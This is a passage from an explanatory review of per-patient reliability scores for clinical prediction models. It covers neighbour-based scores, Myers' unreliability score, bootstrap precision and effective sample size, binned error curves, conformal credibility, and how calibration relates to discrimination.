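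With the density and local fit score, the error rate for predictions of outpatient care fell from about 39% in the lowest interval to 7% in the highest. For predictions of inpatient care it reached zero in the top two intervals, but these held only about two such predictions per test set. On the coronary data, errors among predicted survivors fell steadily in the upper half of the scale. Correia also reports zero error for predicted deaths in the highest intervals, but the accompanying counts include no predicted deaths above 0.8. About 19 of the 28 predicted deaths in each test set scored 0.1 or less. Most patients survived, so a patient predicted to die probably has few neighbours who died. A clinician using this score would have reason to distrust most warnings of death, and would have no highly rated warnings to compare them with.

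The model agreement component largely repeats the information in a patient's distance from the threshold. A logistic regression gives similar risks to similar patients, so it puts a patient's neighbours in different classes mainly when the patient is near the threshold. None of the five scores is the model's own probability, so the benchmark doesn't show whether looking up neighbours detects errors that the probability would miss.

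For a third task, predicting the daily number of respiratory admissions in a Brazilian city, Correia used CONFINE, a purer form of local fit that averages the model's squared errors on the nearest training cases. A companion method, CONFIVE, measures the spread of the neighbours' true values without using the model. The two scores can differ because a model may predict badly where the true values hardly vary. Correia found that adding density to local fit improved the match between scores and errors here too.

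Looking up neighbours requires the training records, which hospitals can rarely share with everyone who uses a model. Some methods, such as relAI, avoid the lookup by training an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input and is less accurate at this for unfamiliar patients. An older proposal needs only averages and other summary statistics of the training data.

### Disagreement with a second model

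Myers and colleagues developed their unreliability score, U, in 2020 for models that predict rare outcomes. It compares the predicted risk with a second estimate derived from the same training data. A large gap means the data don't support a firm prediction. Higher values of U therefore indicate less reliable predictions, the reverse of the other scores in this section.

They tested it on the GRACE score, which here estimates the risk of death within six months. The registry behind it supplied 43,063 patients, of whom 3,078 (7.15%) died. The second estimate takes four steps:

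1. Take the 13,777 patients on whom the GRACE score was developed and summarize the characteristics of those who died and those who survived, using averages and the way the characteristics vary together.
2. Generate at least a million imaginary patients for each group from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions.
3. Run these imaginary patients through the GRACE score and count how often each risk comes up among the deaths and among the survivors. The ratio of the two frequencies is the relative likelihood, β.
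4. Combine β with the prevalence, π, by Bayes' rule.

The second estimate and the score are then:

Second estimate = βπ / (βπ + 1 − π)

U = | second estimate − predicted risk |

Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 30%, the prevalence is 7%, and a risk of 30% is three times as common among imaginary patients who die as among those who survive. The second estimate is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93) = 18%, and U is 0.12.

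Myers and colleagues found that the GRACE score underestimated the risk of death in the 1% of test patients with the highest U (above 0.11). It also distinguished patients who died from survivors less well in this group than in the other 99%, and its Brier score was worse. They adjusted the Brier score for prevalence because it tends to be low when the outcome is rare. When they divided the patients into halves instead, GRACE was only modestly less accurate in the half with higher U, and it overestimated risk there.

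A second test used a model that predicts in-hospital stroke, which occurred in about 0.5% of 16,618 patients. Discrimination was again lower in the worst 1%, but the increase in prediction error was not statistically significant.

Myers and colleagues compared U with the trust score, which belongs to the family of neighbour-based methods. After removing outliers from the training data, it measures how far the new patient is from each class:

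Trust score = distance to the other class / distance to the predicted class

The trust score is 2 if the model predicts survival and the patient is twice as far from the training patients who died as from those who survived. The lower the score, the more the patient resembles the class the model did not predict. For the GRACE score, the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores had prediction errors and discrimination similar to everyone else's. For the stroke model, the least trusted 1% had smaller errors and better discrimination than the rest, the opposite of what a useful trust score should produce.

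This comparison favours U in one respect, because Myers and colleagues judged both scores by the accuracy of the predicted risks, while the trust score concerns the predicted class. They didn't count misclassifications at any decision threshold. Predicting a risk of 15% when it should have been 30% is a large error by their measures, but it may leave the predicted class unchanged.

U is also less specific to the individual than the description "patient-specific" suggests. Myers and colleagues first define a version that uses all the patient's characteristics, but the version they calculate depends only on the predicted risk. Two patients with a GRACE risk of 30% always get the same U, even if one is typical and the other very unusual. In effect, U checks calibration at each level of risk using imaginary patients. Because U depends only on predicted risk, the 1% of patients with the worst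 U all have risks from a limited set of values. Discrimination usually drops when everyone in a group has a similar risk, so part of the loss that Myers and colleagues observed may come from selecting patients by U.

They warn that only high values of U are informative. When U is zero, the two estimates agree, but both may rest on characteristics that barely distinguish the patients who die from those who survive. For example, if both estimates are 50%, U is zero but the predicted class is no better than a coin toss. Their advice to clinicians therefore covers only the 1% of patients with U above 0.11, for whom they recommend obtaining more data.

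### Precision of the risk estimate

A model built on a different sample of patients from the same population would give somewhat different risks. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that developers should report how large this difference could be for each patient. CRASH, a model for patients with traumatic brain injury, already reports this. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 48% to 69%.

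The bootstrap is one general way to obtain such an interval. The developers draw patients at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new dataset of the same size. Some patients appear in it several times and others not at all. The developers rebuild the whole model on this dataset, use it to estimate the risk of the patient in question, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the estimates shows how much the patient's estimated risk depends on who happened to be in the original dataset.

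Riley and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions to compare two models for death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built one on 40,830 patients and the other on a random 500 of them, of whom only 35 had died. For one patient, the small model estimated a risk of 24%, with an interval from 8% to 58%. They conclude that this model could not guide decisions for some patients.

Counting how many of a patient's bootstrap risks fall on each side of the decision threshold also gives something close to a reliability score. Riley and colleagues suggest that if 60% are below the threshold and 40% above, the clinician may want more information before acting. In another of their examples, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but his bootstrap risks average 4.7%, so using the average would change the recommendation.

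This count measures confidence that the risk is on one side of the threshold, not that the predicted class is correct. At ADNEX's 10% threshold, a risk of 12% with an interval from 11% to 13% has practically all its bootstrap risks on the "malignant" side, although most such predictions are false alarms. Riley and colleagues also stress that calibration must come first, because a badly calibrated risk is wrong even if its interval is narrow.

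Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, convert the same spread into a number of patients. If a clinician estimated a risk, p, by observing N similar patients directly, the variance of that estimate would be p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's prediction and solving for N gives the effective sample size:

Effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the predicted risk

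If the predicted risk is 20% and the bootstrap risks have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the effective sample size is 0.16/0.0016 = 100. The prediction is as precise as the event rate observed in 100 similar patients.

Thomassen and colleagues calculated this number for five types of model, all built on the 23,034 American patients in the same heart attack data. They used a variant of the bootstrap that simulates new outcomes from the fitted model, because it had been more accurate in their simulations. They then tested the models on 17,796 patients from other countries, where all five had ROC AUCs of 0.82 or 0.83.

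| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (logistic regression with shrunken weights) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (trees fitted one after another) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

Half the random forest's predictions were therefore no more precise than a risk estimated by counting outcomes among four patients, although the model discriminated as well as the others and was reasonably well calibrated. Interpreting the effective sample size as a number of similar patients also assumes that the model is correct. Logistic regression produces large effective sample sizes because it applies one formula to everyone, so each patient's outcome helps to estimate everyone else's risk. If the formula is wrong for some kind of patient, the estimated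 risk can be inaccurate even when the effective sample size is large.

The highest value in the table, 63,125, is larger than the whole dataset. Thomassen and colleagues observed such values only for patients with extremely low predicted risks. For logistic regression, a standard approximation shows why:

Effective sample size ≈ 1 / (p(1 − p) × variance of the log-odds)

Logistic regression adds up its predictors on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose three patients have log-odds that each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective sample size is 400 for a patient with a risk of 50%, about 5,100 at 2%, and about 100,000 at 0.1%. Uncertainty on the log-odds scale is the same for all three patients, so their effective sample sizes differ only because their risks differ.

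### A precise 50% and an imprecise 2%

Suppose the threshold is 50%. One patient has a 50% risk of a disease, with an effective sample size of 2,500, and another has a 2% risk, with an effective sample size of four. Solving the definition of effective sample size for the variance gives a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for the first patient's risk and 7 points for the second's.

A model can estimate a patient's risk precisely and still predict the wrong class half the time. This happens when the training data include many similar patients, half of whom have the disease, and none of the recorded characteristics indicate which half. More training data would narrow the estimate around 50% but wouldn't make the predicted class more reliable. Only new information about the patient, such as another test, could do that.

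A "no" based on an imprecise risk estimate of 2% is usually right. Among 100 patients with such an estimate, some have true risks well above 2% and others have true risks close to zero. Because they all get a "no", the error rate is the average of their true risks. If that average is 2%, about two of the 100 predictions are wrong, however widely the individual risks vary. The average itself is uncertain, because unusual patients are scarce and calibration is hard to check among them. But even if their average risk were 10%, nine out of ten predictions would be correct.

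The next table shows roughly what each score would be under these assumptions. The patient with the 50% risk has many neighbours in the training data. Half of these neighbours have the disease, and the model puts half of them in each class. The patient with the 2% risk has four neighbours, all healthy and all correctly classified.

| Score | 50% risk, known precisely | 2% risk, known imprecisely |
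|---|---|---|
| Distance from the threshold | 0 points | 48 points |
| Support Reliability Score, if the error model is accurate | 50 | 98 |
| Rule-agreement score, if the correctness models are perfect | 0% | 96% |
| Density alone | 1 | 0.44 |
| Density and local fit | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Trust score | About 1 | Above 1 |
| U, if the second estimate agrees | 0 | 0 |
| Effective sample size | 2,500 | 4 |

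Density and effective sample size give the higher score to the prediction that is wrong half the time. A clinician who used either score to decide what to recheck would accept that prediction and review the one that is probably correct. U doesn't distinguish between the two patients. The density and local fit score ranks them correctly, but it rates the 2% prediction below the middle of its scale because there are only four neighbours.

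Precision matters more when the treatment threshold is low. If doctors treat everyone with a risk of at least 5%, a standard deviation of 7 points around an estimate of 2% leaves doubt about whether to treat the patient, even though the patient probably doesn't have the disease. Riley and colleagues describe a man with an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. He might reasonably decline a biopsy if he were 85 and had several other illnesses, but if he were 40 and healthy, he might want more tests because the interval extends to 10%.

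## Comparing the score with observed error rates

When we compared a precise 50% with an imprecise 2%, we assumed that we knew both patients' true chances of error. In practice, a hospital has to estimate these chances by counting past errors, and it does this the same way whether the score comes from rules, neighbours or a second model.

### Building the error curve

1. Choose the bins, and any cut-off that clinicians will use, before looking at the results.
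2. Run the finished system on patients whose data played no part in building the model or the score. Errors are usually too rare among the training patients, because the model has already adapted to them.
3. Sort these patients into bins by reliability score.
4. In each bin, divide the number of wrong predictions by the number of patients.
5. Calculate an interval for each of these misclassification rates.
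6. Plot the rates against the score, with the intervals as vertical bars.

The next table compares the score with observed error rates for 1,000 imaginary patients, 90 of whom the model misclassified. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which still works when a bin contains few errors.

| Score | Patients | Wrong | Misclassification rate | 95% interval | Pooled error rate, this bin and all higher ones |
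|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 20 | 9 | 45% | 26–66% | 9.0% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 19–44% | 8.3% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 130 | 26 | 20% | 14–28% | 7.1% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 7–14% | 5.0% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 10 | 2% | 1–4% | 2.0% |

The error rate falls from 45% to 2% as the reliability score rises. The lowest bin has only 20 patients, so the interval around its error rate is wide, and there isn't enough data to establish that patients scoring below 0.2 are misclassified more often than those scoring between 0.2 and 0.4.

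### Equal widths or equal numbers

These bins have equal widths, like the ten-point steps in the three-dataset test. Often, most patients have similar scores, so some of these bins are nearly empty. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) therefore recommends bins that each hold about the same number of cases.

Five equal-frequency bins would each hold 200 of the 1,000 patients, and the lowest would cover every score from 0 to 0.6. Its misclassification rate would be 50/200 = 25%, with an interval of 20% to 31%. This estimate is more precise, but a patient with a score of 0.1 would get an error rate of 25%, even though 45% of the predictions with scores below 0.2 were wrong.

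The choice of bins can change a published result. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) calculated the average gap between language models' stated confidence and their accuracy using both kinds of bin on the same answers, and the two results differed by up to 0.037. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-frequency bins generally gave a less biased estimate of this gap, and that the best number of bins depended on the sample size.

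Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives a limit on the number of bins for a related task, which is testing whether a model's predicted distributions are calibrated. If the bins are too wide, deviations in opposite directions cancel out inside them. If they are too narrow, each contains so few cases that chance variation hides the deviation. The limit is:

Maximum number of bins = n²ε⁴ / 8z²

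Here n is the number of cases, ε is the smallest miscalibration the test should detect, and z depends on how often the test may give the wrong answer. In Kipnis's example, 5,000 cases allow 303 bins when ε is 0.127 and the chances of a false alarm and a miss add up to 10%. The limit grows with the square of n, so 500 cases would allow only three bins. The formula doesn't apply directly to error curves, but ten bins is clearly a lot for a few hundred patients.

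In *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023) test the calibration of clinical risk models without grouping patients into bins. Most published checks of reliability scores still use bins, perhaps because a clinician can read them directly.

### One bin, or everyone above a cut-off

The last column of the table gives pooled error rates. The pooled rate for all scores of 0.6 or more is 5%, which is the error rate a clinic can expect if it accepts every prediction in that range. For a patient with a score of 0.65, the relevant rate is 10%, the share of predictions in that patient's bin that were wrong. The pooled rate is lower because it includes 500 patients with higher scores.

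One tool for choosing antibiotics uses a pooled rate as a score for a single case. In *Prediction of Antimicrobial Resistance in Gram-Negative Bacteria From Whole-Genome Sequencing Data*, Van Camp, Haslam and Porollo (2020) built a separate model for each of eight antibiotics. Each model uses the resistance genes found in a bacterial sample to predict whether the bacteria will resist the drug. Laboratory cultures usually take two to four days to detect resistance, while sequencing takes about one.

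Each model's output runs from 0 (susceptible) to 1 (resistant). Van Camp and colleagues first converted it into the probability of the predicted class, so that 0.1 became 0.9. For each converted output c, they then calculated the error rate among all test samples with an output of c or more, and fitted a smooth curve to the results. The score they report is:

Reliability index = 1 − pooled error rate at c

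Correct predictions tended to have a higher index. But an output of exactly 0.5, which favors neither class, has the lowest possible value of c, so its pool contains every test sample and its index equals the model's overall accuracy, apart from any change made by the smoothing. The tobramycin model was 95% accurate, so its least certain prediction would get an index of about 95%. For levofloxacin, the index would be about 81%.

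An index of 90% would thus be fairly good for levofloxacin but below the minimum possible for tobramycin. Van Camp and colleagues note that no single cut-off suits all eight drugs, and these different minimums are probably part of the reason. An index calculated from samples with similar outputs, rather than from all those with higher outputs, would give the coin toss about 50%.

### Ranking and calibration

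When researchers report that a score tracks errors, they usually mean ranking, which requires only that the error rate fall as the score rises. Calibration is stricter, because the error rate must match the one the score implies. If a score is meant to be the probability that a prediction is correct, 30% of predictions with a score of 0.7 should be wrong.

The 1,000 imaginary patients have a score that ranks perfectly and is badly calibrated:

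| Typical score in the bin | Error rate if the score were the chance of being correct | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2% |

The order of the scores is still good enough for choosing which patients to recheck. Squaring every score would change how reliable the predictions appear, but it would leave the order and the errors unchanged.

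The hospital can correct poor calibration by using the error curve to replace each score with the error rate observed for it, but this doesn't fix poor ranking. If predictions scoring 0.3 and 0.9 are wrong equally often, both groups will get the same corrected score, and the clinician will have no basis for trusting one group more than the other.

### No errors among 30 patients

A bin with no observed errors can still have a true error rate well above zero. If the true rate is 10%, the probability that 30 predictions are all correct is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. That is unlikely but not extraordinary, so a true rate of about 10% is still compatible with the data. If there are no errors among n patients, the true rate could be as high as approximately 3/n. To lower this limit to 1%, a study needs about 300 patients and no errors.

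The top bins of published error curves often contain few patients. In the Portuguese heart study, no errors occurred among patients with scores of 90% or more, but there were at most 11 of them, so the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 24%.

Testing the same patients repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. Valente and colleagues calculated the 95% intervals for their three error curves by repeating 5-fold cross-validation five times. For Heart, this gives 25 test sets and 1,515 predictions from only 303 patients. If the same 12 patients scored above 90% every time and the system always classified them correctly, there would be 60 correct predictions. The upper limit for the error rate would be about 5% if these came from 60 different patients, but it is 22% with only 12.

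Intervals from repeated cross-validation show how much the curve varies when researchers split the same patients differently and rebuild the system. They don't properly reflect how much it would vary with a new sample of patients, and they provide no information about other hospitals. If the calculation treats the test sets as independent, going from five repetitions to 20 halves the width of the interval, even though the patients are the same.

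Even without repetitions, the test sets are not independent, because each patient helps to train some models and to test another. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) notes that several popular statistical tests ignore this overlap and are not guaranteed to be correct. In *Cross-validation* (2021), Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani simulated a study with 90 patients and 1,000 measurements for each. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found that the usual 95% intervals from cross-validation had an actual coverage of only 55% across 2,047 real datasets.

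The interval also may not describe the model a hospital installs, which is normally built on all the available patients, because the 25 test sets were used to test 25 other models. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models built on other samples from the same population better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. Their nested form of cross-validation gave intervals with roughly the right coverage in many of their examples. For an error curve, the simplest solution is to test the final system once on enough new patients.

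### Why the bins come first

Researchers who choose bins after seeing the errors can make a worthless score look useful. Suppose every prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever its score, and the study has ten bins of 20 patients. The top bin has a 12% chance of containing no errors, but the chance that at least one of the ten bins contains none is 73%. Someone who searches for a "safe" range of scores will probably find one, and moving the bin edges makes this even more likely.

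Roth measured how this kind of choice affects ROC AUC. Many training programs use a random seed, a number that determines their random steps. Trying ten seeds and reporting the best result raised ROC AUC by 0.045 on average, and 92% of datasets showed some increase. Choosing among different models by their test results raised it by 0.040. Roth estimates that about 90% of such gains come from chance. The gain from picking a seed disappeared in datasets of 5,000 cases, but few clinical studies of reliability scores are that large.

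Equal-frequency bins complicate the advice because their edges depend on the patients' scores. Researchers can fix the number of bins in advance and take the edges from a separate group of patients, as in *Distribution-free binary classification*. The edges then stay the same when the hospital applies the curve to new patients.

### Conformal credibility with few labelled cases

In October 2026, Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity*, used equal-frequency bins to test a score called credibility. It comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that judge a new case by comparing it with past cases whose true class is known. The standard version has four steps:

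1. Divide the labelled cases into a training set and a comparison set, usually called the calibration set, and fit a model to the training set.
2. For each comparison case, calculate how poorly the model's output fits the true class. This is the nonconformity, 0.5 − (probability of that class − highest probability of any other class)/2. With two classes, it equals one minus the probability of the class.
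3. For the new case, calculate the nonconformity of every possible class in turn, and count the comparison cases whose nonconformity is at least as high. The conformal p-value of the class is (that count + 1)/(number of comparison cases + 1).
4. Predict the class with the highest p-value. That p-value is the credibility.

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia, and there are 19 comparison X-rays. The nonconformity of "pneumonia" is 0.1. If 15 comparison X-rays have a nonconformity of 0.1 or more, the p-value is 16/20 = 0.8. The nonconformity of "normal" is 0.9. If one comparison X-ray has a nonconformity of 0.9 or more, the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. The prediction is pneumonia, with a credibility of 0.8.

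Credibility can rank predictions, but a credibility of 0.8 doesn't mean that a prediction has an 80% chance of being correct. If the new cases resemble the comparison cases, the p-values of the true classes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This held in a run of 4,900 chest X-rays by Zhou and Zhan, where the true class had a p-value of 0.1 or less for 490 and of 0.2 or less for 964. Even a model that never made a mistake would therefore give about a fifth of its predictions a credibility of 0.2 or less. Zhou and Zhan state that their analysis mainly assesses ranking rather than calibration.

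The standard version also adds little to the model's own probabilities. It converts the gap between the two highest probabilities into a position among the comparison cases, so it must rank patients in the same order as that gap, apart from ties.

Its other weakness is instability when labelled cases are scarce. With 100 cases, Zhou and Zhan used 80 for training and 20 for comparison, so credibility could change only in steps of 1/21, almost five percentage points. A different division would produce a different model and different comparison cases. They tried three ways of reducing this variation, each of which averages the p-values from 100 models:

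- Bootstrapped: redraw the training set with replacement each time, but keep the comparison set.
- Randomized: divide the labelled cases afresh each time.
- Out-of-bag: draw a training set from all the labelled cases with replacement, and use the cases left out of the draw for comparison.

Each experiment used logistic regression and was repeated ten times. The simulation and pneumonia results are for 200 labelled cases.

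| Task | Test cases per run | Cases per bin | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, out-of-bag | Accuracy from the lowest to the highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, two classes | 1,200 | 240 | 69% | 69% | Rose with every method |
| Pneumonia on children's chest X-rays | 624 | About 125 | 90% | 92% | Rose with every method, to nearly 100% |
| Twelve medicinal herbs, identified by an electronic nose | 120 | 24 | 84% | 92% | Standard method fell from bin 4 to bin 5; the others rose throughout |
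| Three breast cancer subtypes, from gene activity | About 237 | About 47 | 87% | 89% | Rose with every method, to nearly 100% |

Zhou and Zhan regard the drop on the herb data as a flaw in the standard method, since the most credible fifth of predictions should not be less accurate than the next fifth. Wider bins could have hidden the problem. But chance could explain a small drop, because each bin has 24 cases, so a single additional error lowers its accuracy by about four percentage points, and the ten test sets came from the same 600 samples.

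On all four tasks, correct predictions had higher average credibility than wrong ones. The three averaging methods did not consistently widen this difference, so their main advantage is stability. For the simulation and pneumonia tasks, Zhou and Zhan kept the test cases fixed, changed the training sample ten times, and calculated the standard deviation of each case's credibility. Credibility varied least with the out-of-bag method, followed by the randomized method.

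An error curve can't show whether a patient's score changes with the training sample. If a patient's credibility is 0.2 with one training sample and 0.8 with another, the patient falls in a low bin the first time and a high bin the second, and the error rate may still decrease as credibility rises in both curves. Stability is desirable, but like repeatability it doesn't make the score right. Averaging 100 values makes almost any score more stable, and here it also removes the mathematical guarantee attached to a single conformal p-value.

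### Turning the curve into a probability for a new patient

Once a hospital has an error curve, it can look up the error rate for a new patient's score. In the table of 1,000 patients, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an error rate of 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. This method is crude for patients near the edge of a score range, since a score of 0.79 gives an error rate of 10% and a score of 0.81 gives 2%.

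*Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI* (Cabitza, 2026) proposes two measures that start from the patient's own score. One, the local predictive value, is the share of correct predictions among earlier cases with similar confidence scores. With a window of 0.1 on either side of the score, the patients scoring 0.79 and 0.81 would share most of their comparison cases and get similar values.

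The local value is erratic where there are few earlier cases. For example, it is 100% if there are only four and the model predicted all four correctly. Cabitza's other measure, the credible predictive value, also uses the global predictive value, which is the share of all the model's positive (or negative) predictions that are correct. It starts with the global value as a prior and updates it with the local cases using Bayes' rule.

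A standard way to do such an update is to express the prior as a number of imaginary earlier cases. Suppose 80% of all positive predictions are correct, and we give this prior the weight of ten cases, eight correct and two incorrect. A new patient has a positive prediction, and the four earlier positive predictions with similar scores were all correct. Adding the counts gives 12 correct and two incorrect, so the estimated chance that the new prediction is correct is 12/14 = 86%. The update gives a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value of that chance is, with 95% of its area between 64% and 98%.

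| Earlier cases with similar scores | Right | Local predictive value | After the update | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 86% | 64–98% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 69% | 45–88% |
| 200 | 190 | 95% | 94% | 91–97% |

The prior hardly affects the estimate when there are 200 local cases, but with only four or six it moves the estimate a long way, by an amount that depends on the chosen weight of ten. Cabitza tested the two measures on medical imaging datasets and suggests that a large difference between them identifies patients for whom the local evidence is too thin or misleading.

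The second row shows a danger in using the overall average as the prior. If this patient's score is low, we already expect more errors than average, yet the update raises the estimate from 50% to 69%. The prior makes the least reliable predictions look better where data are scarce. A prior for the whole curve would avoid some of this, because it could use the error rates at neighbouring scores. *Combining Priors with Experience* (2024) takes this approach for ordinary calibration curves. It fits one continuous curve to all the cases, using a family of plausible shapes derived from beta distributions. According to the paper, this needs only 3/B as many cases as a method with B separate bins, or 30% as many for ten bins.

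## How the error curve depends on the model's discrimination

A hospital that looks up error rates on a curve needs to know whether the curve still applies when the model gets better or worse at separating sick from well patients. Valente and colleagues write that their three curves "depend on the overall predictive performances", with fewer misclassifications where the model classifies better. The overall error rate does fall as the model classifies better, but whether the curve moves depends on what the reliability score measures.

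### Better bins or better predictions

The overall error rate is an average of the rates in the bins, weighted by the number of patients in each:

Overall misclassification rate = sum over all bins of (share of patients × misclassification rate in the bin)

For the 1,000 imaginary patients in five score bins, multiplying each bin's share of patients by its error rate and adding the results gives an overall error rate of (2% × 45%) + (5% × 30%) + (13% × 20%) + (30% × 10%) + (50% × 2%) = 9%. A better model could reduce this total by making fewer errors in each bin, which would lower the curve, or by giving patients higher scores. If 100 patients moved from the middle bin to the top one and every bin kept its error rate, the total would fall to 7.2% but the curve would not change.

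When a score is calibrated, better discrimination changes how many patients receive each score, but not the error rate at that score. For example, under perfect correctness models the rule-agreement score equals |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of disease. At a threshold of 50%, a prediction with this score is wrong with probability (1 − score)/2. So 30% of predictions scoring 40% are wrong, whatever the disease and however good the model, though better discrimination makes scores of 40% rarer.

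If a score is unrelated to errors, every bin has the overall error rate, so the curve is flat and falls by exactly as much as that rate when the model improves. Most real scores lie between this case and perfect calibration, so a curve that drops clearly as discrimination improves is a sign that the score is miscalibrated for at least one of the models.

### Two groups of patients

*Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (Chen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to show that calibration and discrimination are separate. In a version with one measurement, x, half the patients are sick. x is normally distributed with mean d/2 in sick patients and −d/2 in well patients, and its standard deviation is 1 in both groups. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

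1. The ROC AUC is Φ(d/√2).
2. The log-odds of disease are d × x, which gives a perfectly calibrated risk, p.
3. A risk of 50% corresponds to x = 0, so the overall misclassification rate is Φ(−d/2).
4. The reliability score |2p − 1| is above s when x is more than t away from zero, where t = ln((1 + s)/(1 − s))/d.
5. The share of patients who score above s and are correctly classified is Φ(d/2 − t). The share who score above s and are misclassified is Φ(−d/2 − t).

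For a ROC AUC of 0.90, d is 1.28 × √2 = 1.81, and the overall error rate is Φ(−0.906) = 18.2%. For scores above 80%, t is ln(9)/1.81 = 1.21. Of all patients, 38.0% have a correct prediction with a score in this range and 1.7% have a wrong one, so 39.7% score above 80%. For scores above 40%, t is 0.47 and the corresponding shares are 67.0% correct and 8.5% wrong, so the pooled error rate is 8.5/75.4 = 11%.

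| | AUC 0.75 | AUC 0.90 | AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.95 | 1.81 | 3.29 |
| Overall misclassification rate | 32% | 18% | 5% |
| Patients scoring below 40% | 57% | 25% | 5% |
| Patients scoring 40–80% | 39% | 36% | 10% |
| Patients scoring above 80% | 4% | 40% | 85% |
| Pooled error rate for scores above 40% | 20% | 11% | 3% |
| Error rate at a score of exactly 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate at a score of exactly 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

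Among patients with scores above 40%, the pooled error rate falls from 20% under the worst model to 3% under the best, but the error curve is the same in all three columns. A patient with a score of 40% is therefore equally likely to be misclassified under any of the three models.

Calibrated models can still have different error rates in a wide bin. In a single bin for all scores above 80%, the error rate would be 7% for the weakest model and 1% for the strongest, because the strongest scores most of these patients close to 100%. The difference is much smaller in the ten-point bins that Valente and colleagues used, because the error rate for a calibrated score of this kind changes by only five percentage points from one end of such a bin to the other. If two curves differ by more than five points in one of these bins, and there are enough patients to rule out chance, at least one of the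 scores is miscalibrated.

The approximation can be good even though real patients' scores don't follow two exact bell curves. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, tested an equivalent formula for the AUC on 9,298 patients with heart attacks. For a model with many predictors of death, the formula gave 0.855 and the actual AUC was 0.853. It was less accurate for age alone, giving 0.790 when the actual AUC was 0.759.

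Calibration is also separate from discrimination when risks don't follow a bell curve. Chen and colleagues wrote partly to correct an earlier claim that no perfectly calibrated model can have an AUC above 0.83. The proof assumed that patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) reports simulations of 100,000 people with perfectly accurate risks. The AUC was 0.83 when risks were evenly spread, 0.67 when most were near the middle, and 0.93 when most were near 0 or 1.

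*Model-Based ROC Curve* explains that a model's measured discrimination depends partly on the mix of patients in the sample, so it can change even when the model does not. A hospital with many borderline cases will get a lower AUC than one where most patients are clearly sick or clearly well. If the predicted risks remain calibrated at both hospitals, the same error curve applies, but more patients at the first hospital will have low reliability scores.

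### Few errors above 40% on Breast

The model for Breast had the same balanced accuracy, 95%, as the two-group model with an AUC of 0.99, so the two-group model shows roughly how a calibrated score would behave on such a dataset. Of 569 patients, about 538 would score above 40%, and only 16 of those would be misclassified. We should therefore expect very few errors above 40% from a calibrated score on a dataset this easy.

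A score that understates reliability could produce the same pooled result. In the second row of the next table, many patients have middling scores even though their predictions are nearly always correct.

| | Scores of 40–80% | Scores above 80% | Pooled, above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | 10 wrong of 57 (18%) | 6 wrong of 481 (1%) | 16 wrong of 538 (3%) |
| Score that is too low | 10 wrong of 300 (3%) | 6 wrong of 238 (3%) | 16 wrong of 538 (3%) |

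If a clinician's patient scores 60%, the chance of error is about 20% in the first case and 3% in the second. The number of patients and errors in each bin would show which case applies, but the paper's text doesn't give them.

The plotted rates alone are weak evidence because a good model leaves few patients in the middle of the range. The calibrated model puts only about ten of the 569 patients between 40% and 50%, and two or three of those should be misclassified. A test set of about 114 patients would contain two such patients, with about an even chance that neither would be misclassified. A misclassification rate near zero in this bin could mean that the score is too low, but it could also be luck.

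The three datasets also cover effectively only two levels of discrimination, because Heart and Mammo have almost the same AUC. Breast is the only example of the higher level, and it differs from the others in its disease, its measurements and the rules the program selected, any of which could affect how well the score is calibrated.

### Equal AUCs with different curves

Any transformation that keeps the risks in the same order leaves the ROC AUC unchanged, but it can greatly change the reliability scores.

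Suppose someone doubles every log-odds value in the two-group model with an AUC of 0.90. The predicted risks move away from 50%, toward 0% or 100%. The order of the risks and the predicted classes at a threshold of 50% stay the same, so the AUC is still 0.90 and the overall error rate is still 18%. But the model is now overconfident. A displayed score of 80% means odds of 9 to 1 that the prediction is correct, while the true odds are only 3 to 1. Halving the original log-odds instead makes the model underconfident.

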